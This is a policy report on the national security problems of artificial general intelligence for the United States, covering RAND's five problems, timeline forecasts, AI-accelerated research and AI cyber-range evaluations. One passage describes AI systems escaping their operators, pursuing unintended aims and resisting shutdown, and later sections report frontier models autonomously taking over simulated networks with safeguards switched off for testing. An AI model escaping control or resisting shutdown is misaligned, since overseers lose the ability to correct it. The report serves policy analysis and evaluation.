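# The national security problems of artificial general intelligence for the United States

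## What artificial general intelligence is, and the five security problems it raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build one, though they disagree about what would count. AGI matters to the United States government for security as well as economic reasons, because a system able to design drugs or write software might also break into networks or help someone build a weapon. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a nonprofit that researches public policy and defense, sorted the dangers into five problems. Mitre presented the list to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee the following month, in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

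According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a piece about automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of AI researchers looking for a book title came up with the same term independently, and it spread from them.

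Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The two words mark different points on a scale, but writers on security often run them together. Mitre's own definition of AGI takes in "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence", so some of what he fears from AGI others would file under superintelligence. (The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, a relabeling that Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explained for Defense One.)

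### Has it arrived?

Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

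The AI researcher François Chollet approaches general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and the foundation ARC Prize builds tests on that idea. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar environments with no instructions, so the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserves its internal reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By this standard, the answer to whether Astra is AGI lies somewhere between "not quite" and "yes", depending on the software around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI".

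*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a different standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures it with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Only a score of 100% signifies AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems scored in 2025 fall short because they combine high scores on knowledge with serious deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. It is unknown whether the newer Astra meets this standard, because the AGI Society found that nobody had yet tested it on several of the proposed dimensions. Huxiu notes that OpenAI has defined AGI by economic value and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. Tests of this kind would not show whether a system meets either definition.

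An example with invented numbers shows why the gap between definitions matters for security. Let a test cover ten abilities with equal weight, and let a system reach full adult level on nine of them and zero on long-term memory. It scores 90%, and by the adult standard it is not AGI. It might still find flaws in software faster than any human team, and the owner of the network under attack would get little comfort from the missing tenth. (The missing memory might matter more in an operation that runs for months.)

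A company's announcement of AGI, or a skeptic's denial, therefore does not establish when the danger begins. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". The term no longer has any bearing even on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Brockman told reporters. It is more useful to ask what a given system can do, how reliably, and at what cost compared with the alternatives.

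### What the companies build, and why the atomic bomb is a poor guide

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, to improve the model's outputs. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training, so theft of weights is a security concern in its own right. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

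Compute means the chips and processing time used to train and run a model, often measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010. Developers also use compute after training, since many models do better on hard problems when they have more processing time to reason before answering. Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and needs a great many to run it on a national scale.

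Private companies do this work. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as the frontier laboratories that reported scores on its tests. Huxiu says Chinese models are catching up quickly.

The physics behind the atomic bomb also began outside government, but physicists went to the president within a year of the discovery of fission becoming public. Leo Szilard drafted a letter, Albert Einstein signed it, and an economist close to Franklin Roosevelt delivered it on October 11, 1939. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and gave it $6,000, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) traces the Manhattan Project to that letter. By the summer of 1945, the government had paid for and built a bomb in secret.

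Private companies and investors provide most of the money for AGI. Pruet and colleagues put American private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, and say that the largest cloud companies were spending several times that amount on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Department of Defense's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. The comparison is loose, because much of the private money buys data centers that serve ordinary customers, and the comparison comes from a company with an interest in looking important. Still, the shift toward private funding is hard to dispute. In RAND's video of his testimony, Mitre said that the technology is "not being developed by government" and that officials therefore have to work to find out what exists. Unlike plutonium, AI is also sold to the public by the companies that build it.

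### The five problems

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of one million programmers at the touch of a button, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. In this scenario, the government learns of the model's ability from the company's announcement. Because programming is a narrow skill, the government would face this problem whether or not anyone agreed to call the model AGI.

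Creating a million programmers at the "touch of a button" depends on having enough compute. Pruet and colleagues estimate very roughly that the United States has more than five million AI chips. If each programmer needed one chip (an illustrative figure), a million of them would use as much as a fifth of that stock, and the model would be a strategic shock. If each needed ten, they would require ten million chips, which may be twice what the country has, and the model would be a scarce resource.

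From this kind of capability Mitre derives five problems:

1. Decisive weapons, which RAND calls "wonder weapons": a sudden capability, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind, gives its first owner an advantage that latecomers cannot cancel in time.
2. Systemic shifts in power: states that adopt AGI at scale change the terms of military competition, for instance between forces that hide and forces that search for them, and gain influence over states that adopt it badly.
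3. Non-experts enabled to build weapons of mass destruction: the system acts as a "malicious mentor" that explains the specific steps and puts them in context for someone without the training.
4. AI systems acting as independent agents: a system with enough skill and autonomy escapes its operators, pursues aims that they did not intend (misalignment) and in the extreme case resists shutdown (loss of control).
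5. Instability: states and companies race for a lead that they believe to be decisive, and fear of losing the race tempts one of them to attack or to arm first.

Mitre says only that each of these "might" or "could" happen, and he qualifies some further. For example, he says that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a briefing he gave that June, reports that no wonder weapon existed at the time.

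The first two problems also conflict over how much it matters to develop AGI first. A decisive weapon favors the state that gets it first. On systemic shifts, Mitre relies on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. If AGI follows that history, a lead of a few months is worth much less than the first problem implies. Much of the disagreement about strategy stems from this question.

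The five problems also begin at different levels of capability. The first could come from a system that is superhuman at one thing. The second depends on breadth, reliability and price. The third requires expert knowledge and the ability to guide a beginner patiently, but no autonomy. The fourth depends on autonomy. The fifth may need no capability at all, since Mitre argues that what nations believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. Each problem therefore needs its own evidence, and a single verdict on whether AGI has arrived cannot settle all five.

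### Deterrence and the second strike

The first and fifth problems both rest on ideas from the nuclear age. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that the attack would fail or that the punishment would outweigh the gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends mostly on the threat of punishment, which requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Under the logic of mutual assured destruction, neither side can gain by striking first because both have this capability. Submarines provide much of it, and Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding their missile submarines as central to deterrence.

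A simple example shows how reliable this is and how it could fail. Suppose a country keeps five submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all five is about 3% (0.5⁵), too low for any sane attacker to risk a strike. At 90% per submarine, it rises to about 59%. But this calculation assumes that finding one submarine doesn't help in finding the next, and a new kind of sensor that worked on one would probably work on all of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two ways AI might undermine a country's ability to retaliate: better intelligence on where warheads, missiles and submarines are, and fast autonomous weapons that knock out command systems before anyone can give the order. Both remain possibilities, and Pruet and colleagues, who take the submarine case seriously, say that nobody can yet estimate how much AI will speed up the underlying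 science.

### Why the problems cannot be solved one at a time

RAND's main warning, which Mitre stressed in the June briefing, is that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on another. For example, if the US government fears that a rival will develop a decisive weapon, it will want American companies to move faster, which leaves less time to test whether their systems stay under control and gives the rival more reason for alarm. Similarly, releasing capable models widely helps a country adopt them, but it also makes them available to non-experts with bad intentions.

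The conflict appears when officials have to choose. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of a scenario exercise, participants debated the danger of China reaching AGI before an American firm. Their view of how long a first mover's advantage would last affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI development but could weaken crisis stability with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored action against China's progress. Participants based much of their judgment on how they ranked the five problems, when they should have based it on evidence.

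Some measures avoid this drawback. Protecting model weights from theft helps against both rival states and terrorists. Mitre's first recommendation, that security officials learn what the technology can currently do, is hard to object to however one ranks the problems.

Other analysts divide the subject differently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts by the routes through which the United States or China might gain or lose power, including economic growth and new military capabilities, and argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It covers benefits and influence over information, which RAND's list omits, but has no separate category for a non-expert acting alone with a pathogen. Pruet and colleagues, in a paper from OpenAI, sort by three pathways through which AI affects statecraft: deterrence and force, the resources behind national power,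 and the ability to read the strategic environment. They discuss increasingly capable AI in general, which avoids the dispute over what counts as AGI, and none of their pathways is about loss of control. RAND's list is the most useful of the three for finding dangers, while the other two are better for judging the second problem, which concerns who gains.

An assessment of AGI for American security should start with timing, because a danger that may arrive within two years calls for different preparations from one that may take twenty. The next step is to judge each of the five claimed dangers on its own evidence. That has to be done before anyone can judge the remedies, which include protecting the American lead, directing the companies and negotiating limits with China. The conflicts between remedies come last, because weighing one danger against another requires an estimate of the size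 of both.

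## Forecasting its arrival, and planning without a date

Forecasts of AGI draw on measured trends in what AI systems can do, panels of forecasters, and models of what happens when AI speeds up AI research. In 2026, the forecast dates ranged from 2027 to 2050. Part of that range comes from disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### Measured trends

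The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR collects tasks from software engineering and research, times skilled people on them (or estimates how long they would need), and has each model attempt them. It then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

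In January, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Five more doublings would take Opus 4.5's horizon to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take 445 days at the fastest rate and 980 at the slowest, so the forecast date varies by almost a year and a half depending on which trend one extends.

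The method works worst on long tasks, which are the ones that matter for AGI. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. When a model passes nearly every task, little data remains to fix the upper end of the curve, so a few badly estimated tasks can move the result by many hours. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could address this by adding longer tasks, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that these cost more and more to build and validate.

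Other measures avoid the ceiling by combining many tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four such measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem at length before answering.

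Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research. These show AI systems succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. The comparison is also rough, since nobody chose the companies' tasks to match METR's. But Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and a large gap remained.

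### Panels of forecasters

A structured panel asks many people for probabilities on the same question, with a fixed definition, and repeats the exercise to see how their answers change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests.

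Those dates come with two conditions. The institute's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a system that beat nearly all programmers and lawyers but not the best financial analysts would fail. And the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panelist gave 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply something like a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. (Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the direction is clear.)

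Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, had also moved to later dates before the summer. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and, on a similar-sounding question, the "first general AI system" four years later, in October 2032.

A panel can consider factors that no trend line captures, such as regulation or a war over Taiwan. But it updates its forecasts slowly, and the median doesn't show how much the members disagree.

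### Models of AI speeding up AI research

If AI helps improve AI, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. Four generations then take about 29 months instead of 48. But if each generation is also 1.5 times as hard to achieve as the one before, each still takes 12 months. Most of the dispute over an "intelligence explosion" is about whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder, and whether something AI can't easily supply, such as chips for experiments, will limit progress.

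The AI Futures Project builds models of this kind. In April 2026 its forecasters gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much computing and algorithmic progress such a system would need. By August it saw "huge weaknesses" in this method, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. It now prefers to estimate how much faster AI makes engineers and to extend that trend.

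In November the group moved its dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Of the several methods they tried, their full model gave February 2027 after they discarded every run that did not match the latest evidence, and extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from the same METR report or from Anthropic's own figures. In August even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that they now believe has happened.

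On November 19, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts warn superintelligence may arrive as soon as the following year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The same article puts the consensus among people worried about AI risks at a few years. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who shares most of those worries, puts the odds of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even.

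| Forecast, 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
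| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Each row of the table describes a different event, so an average of the dates would be meaningless. The second and last rows are the most comparable, since both cover nearly all desk work. Their forecasts are still decades apart, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The Institute also surveyed its panel in the spring, before the evidence that led the AI Futures group to revise its forecast.

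### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

That evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

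The estimate depends heavily on whose models are counted. On Anthropic's in-house index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that other choices of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a 1.9-fold pace implies that AI alone multiplies progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their model. A 1.4-fold pace implies only about 1.3, which would have made the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 harder to reach.

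Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment.

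The most dramatic estimate deserves the least weight: in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) also objected to a staff survey that Anthropic relied on earlier in the year, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

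OpenAI's evidence points toward a slower process. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Its employees still valued AI's help, and many used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the recent acceleration. Their finding and METR's could both hold, because spending also buys staff, data and experiments.

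Anthropic's speed-up may also be partly temporary. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four possible causes of an earlier jump in the company's scores: Anthropic was catching up with competitors, it had trained an unusually large model, its models were learning general skills that carry over between tasks, or its researchers had become much more productive. Catching up happens once, and a company can't keep multiplying the size of its models at the same rate, but the other two causes would persist.

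AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount, but the process reinforces itself only if the speed-up keeps growing. A company that doubled its pace and then stayed there would reach AGI sooner, without an intelligence explosion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes people still in control of the work, with AI mostly assisting, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Another year of measurements would make the trend much clearer, but a government that waited for them would lose a year of preparation.

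### From odds to lead times

A plan built on one date fails when the date moves. The AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025 had AI automating coding in 2027. At the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had moved that milestone into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. By November 2026, the group expected an even more capable system in 2027. The forecasters were right to change their minds, but a department that had tied its budget to their forecasts would have had to replace its plan twice in a year.

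thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it has no fallback should AGI come later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe one way of meeting both demands. At a workshop in Ottawa in 2025, officials and researchers worked with five trajectories to 2030, from a stall in progress to runaway growth, and asked what each would require of governments. The recommendation that came out of it was to prepare for AGI within five years without assuming that it will come.

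Scenarios do not tell anyone how much to spend, and for that one needs probabilities. Take two views of the future, with invented numbers. The fast view gives a 60% chance of AGI within five years, and the slow view gives 10%. An official who finds the slow view somewhat more convincing might weight it at 0.6 and the fast view at 0.4. The chance of AGI within five years is then:

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30

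A programme that takes five years has a 30% chance of coming too late. The calculation only works if both views are about the same event, so the official has to define that event before assigning weights.

The same method gives the odds for other lead times. The table below assumes that the risk under each view is spread evenly over the years, at about 17% a year for the fast view and 2% for the slow one. The lead times are also invented.

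| Measure | Lead time | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan and a reporting channel with AI companies | 1 year | 8% |
| Better protection for model weights | 2 years | 15% |
| New training and procurement across a military service | 5 years | 30% |
| Replacement of a major weapon system | 10 years | 45% |

By the same figures, if the official delays the five-year programme by two years in the hope of better evidence, the chance of being too late rises from 30% to about 37%. Waiting may be worth that added risk for an expensive measure that would be useless if the slow view is right, but it makes little sense for a cheap one.

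Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time understates the chance of acting too late. If the fast view's whole 60% falls within the first two years, which is closer to what the November forecasts imply, even the two-year measure comes too late about 26% of the time. The case for starting early does not depend heavily on the weights. Giving the fast view a weight of 0.2 puts the chance that a five-year measure comes too late at 20%, and giving it 0.7 puts that chance at 45%. People who disagree strongly about AGI can agree that a one-in-five chance of being late justifies starting the quick measures now.

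A useful test for slow and expensive measures comes from Fist, Khan and colleagues, who ask in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any measure cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never arrives. They also want measures not to slow the spread of existing AI or put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A long programme that fails the test of costs and benefits can often start with a cheap stage, such as a design or a pilot, which shortens the remaining lead time before anyone commits the full budget.

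### What to watch, at home and in China

There may be no announcement to wait for. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence could turn out to be "neither discrete nor observable", and recommends that the government track both the inputs to AGI and important thresholds of performance. In the United States the useful signs include:

- The gap between internal and public models. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the acceleration shows clearly only when one counts them. Anyone watching public releases sees it late.
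- Success rates on real research tasks, month by month, of the kind OpenAI has begun to publish.
- The share of research that AI completes without human help. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose their progress toward automation, and note that most such information is now voluntary or secret.
- Improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published its own trend in November and proposed the measure as a way to pace development.
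- Companies' own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning line for automated research. METR published that in November, almost four months later.

American intelligence agencies face tight legal limits on collecting information about American companies, so most of these signs have to come from the companies themselves or from outside evaluators. China calls for ordinary intelligence work:

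- Inputs: advanced chips, electricity for large data centers, and single training runs of unusual size.
- Priorities. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's. A shift of compute from paying customers to research would suggest that this had changed.
- Secrecy, for instance when a laboratory that used to publish its methods stops, or keeps its best model for internal use.
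- Attempts to steal weights or training methods. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher, in which case China's date depends partly on America's.

An indicator is worth collecting if it would change the odds. Suppose an agency confirms that AI now runs most experiments at a leading laboratory without supervision, and analysts judge this three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one (again, an invented figure). The weight on the fast view rises from 0.4 to about 0.67, and the chance that the five-year programme comes too late rises from 30% to 43%. Analysts should write down such ratios before the evidence arrives, because afterwards it is too easy to believe they had expected it all along.

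A high benchmark score in either country is evidence of capability, but only weak evidence of fielded power. CNAS argues that capability does not automatically become power, and poor reliability alone can delay the transition. A system that succeeds at 80% of its steps will complete a ten-step operation about 11% of the time if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. Estimating when a rival could use AGI in war therefore also requires forecasting how long it would take to get from a working model to a force that can rely on it.

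## Testing the claim that it would yield a decisive weapon

Militaries need years of training, procurement and repair before they can rely on most inventions. A decisive weapon would be an exception, so a few months' lead in AI might decide the contest between the United States and China.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this claim, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, and the leader's advantage then grows by itself. The leader uses that advantage to design new weapons that quickly and cheaply neutralize everyone else's defenses. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI on automated research is mixed so far. The steps about weapons and war would need their own evidence even if an intelligence explosion occurred.

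Writers differ on how powerful a weapon must be to count as decisive. *Against racing to AGI* borrows the term "decisive strategic advantage" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. American planners need a lower threshold, because a weapon that let China seize Taiwan while American forces sat in port, unable to see what was happening, would be a disaster for Washington even if it did not give China world domination.

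### Three tests

A capability is decisive if it passes three tests:

1. **Confidence.** Before attacking, the attacker has good reason to believe that the weapon will work at full scale, the first time.
2. **No timely counter.** The victim cannot repair the damage, work around it or hit back by other means before the outcome is settled, and did not adapt while the attacker was still preparing.
3. **A political result.** The damage makes the victim give up something the attacker wants, or lets the attacker take it.

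How much confidence an attacker needs depends on how much it would lose by failing. Let G be the attacker's gain from success, L its loss from failure, and p the probability of success. Attacking has a positive expected value only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed L / (G + L). If the potential loss equals the potential gain, p must exceed 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, p must exceed 99%, and such a ratio is plausible when failure means nuclear weapons landing on the attacker's cities. Real leaders may be more cautious or more desperate than this formula implies, but it still shows why a success rate that is excellent for espionage could be far too low for a nuclear strike.

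An assessor can estimate the chance that the capability passes each test, given that it has passed the earlier ones, and multiply the results. For example, invented estimates of 50%, 30% and 40% give a 6% chance of a decisive weapon. The usual error is to assume, from impressive evidence on the first test, that the capability also passes the other two.

### A first strike in cyberspace

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", a cyberattack that prevents the victim from responding with one of its own. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the victim nothing to retaliate with.

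Even if AGI enabled a cyber strike that left a country unable to hack back, the country would still have its aircraft, submarines and missiles, unless the strike also reached the networks that command them. Those networks are likely to be among its best protected.

The best public evidence on what AI can do to a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against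 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate from about 31% to 83%. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could therefore be partly luck, though the success on the second range makes that less likely. AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks. In February it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

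Neither range had security staff or defensive tools. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one. In a first strike on a major power, an attacker would have to break in from outside to the networks of a military that expects to be attacked.

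### The harder range

AISI then built a range that closed part of the gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the range as a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

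Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post says just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run.) The same article says the range had automated protection on its machines but still lacked a security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Its software patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI had switched off one protective feature for technical reasons. A setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

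Some caveats suggest that the results understate what AI can do. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But Haigh also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

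A model that fails one time in five would still succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts about 7% of the time. The twelve successes on Zero Energy therefore cannot assure a planner that the model would compromise dozens of different networks within the same hour while defenders were active in all of them.

*Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models, as OpenAI's first at the "Critical" level for cyber, the top of the company's scale. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved that level for models that could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. AISI's result fits the rating, and AI agents had by then broken into real systems as well as simulated ones. But the rating bears mainly on the first test, because it covers what someone could do with the model if it had no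 safeguards, and not whether the victim could recover or would give in.

### Finding flaws against fixing them

AI that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for the network's owner. The important number for the attacker is how many flaws it can use at a given moment. In a steady state, this equals the rate at which it finds flaws multiplied by the average time each one stays open. The figures below are invented.

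| Situation | Flaws found per month | Months before repair | Usable at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| AI speeds up discovery only | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| AI speeds up discovery and repair equally | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Owners repair within two weeks | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

A fivefold jump in discovery is a catastrophe, a wash or an improvement for the defender, depending on repair.

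There is good evidence that defenders can find flaws with the same tools. When AISI used several frontier models to search a test copy of its own systems, every model found flaws worth fixing. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports from trials with its own security teams that the way they organized the work mattered more than which model they used, and that many models near the frontier do about equally well at scanning code. If that holds generally, a country a few months behind in AI could still find most of the flaws in its own systems that the leader could find, and the leader's advantage would be small. Zero Energy is evidence for a larger advantage, because models went from total failure to total success there in one generation. The best model's advantage may lie mostly in carrying out an attack from start to finish, which is a larger job than scanning code.

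Someone also has to fix each flaw after it is found. Haigh wants organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan or patch them. Companies can sometimes do that, but a navy cannot take its destroyers offline just because their software is old, and it has to test each change before trusting a ship to it. Repairs are therefore likely to be slowest in some of the systems that matter most in a war.

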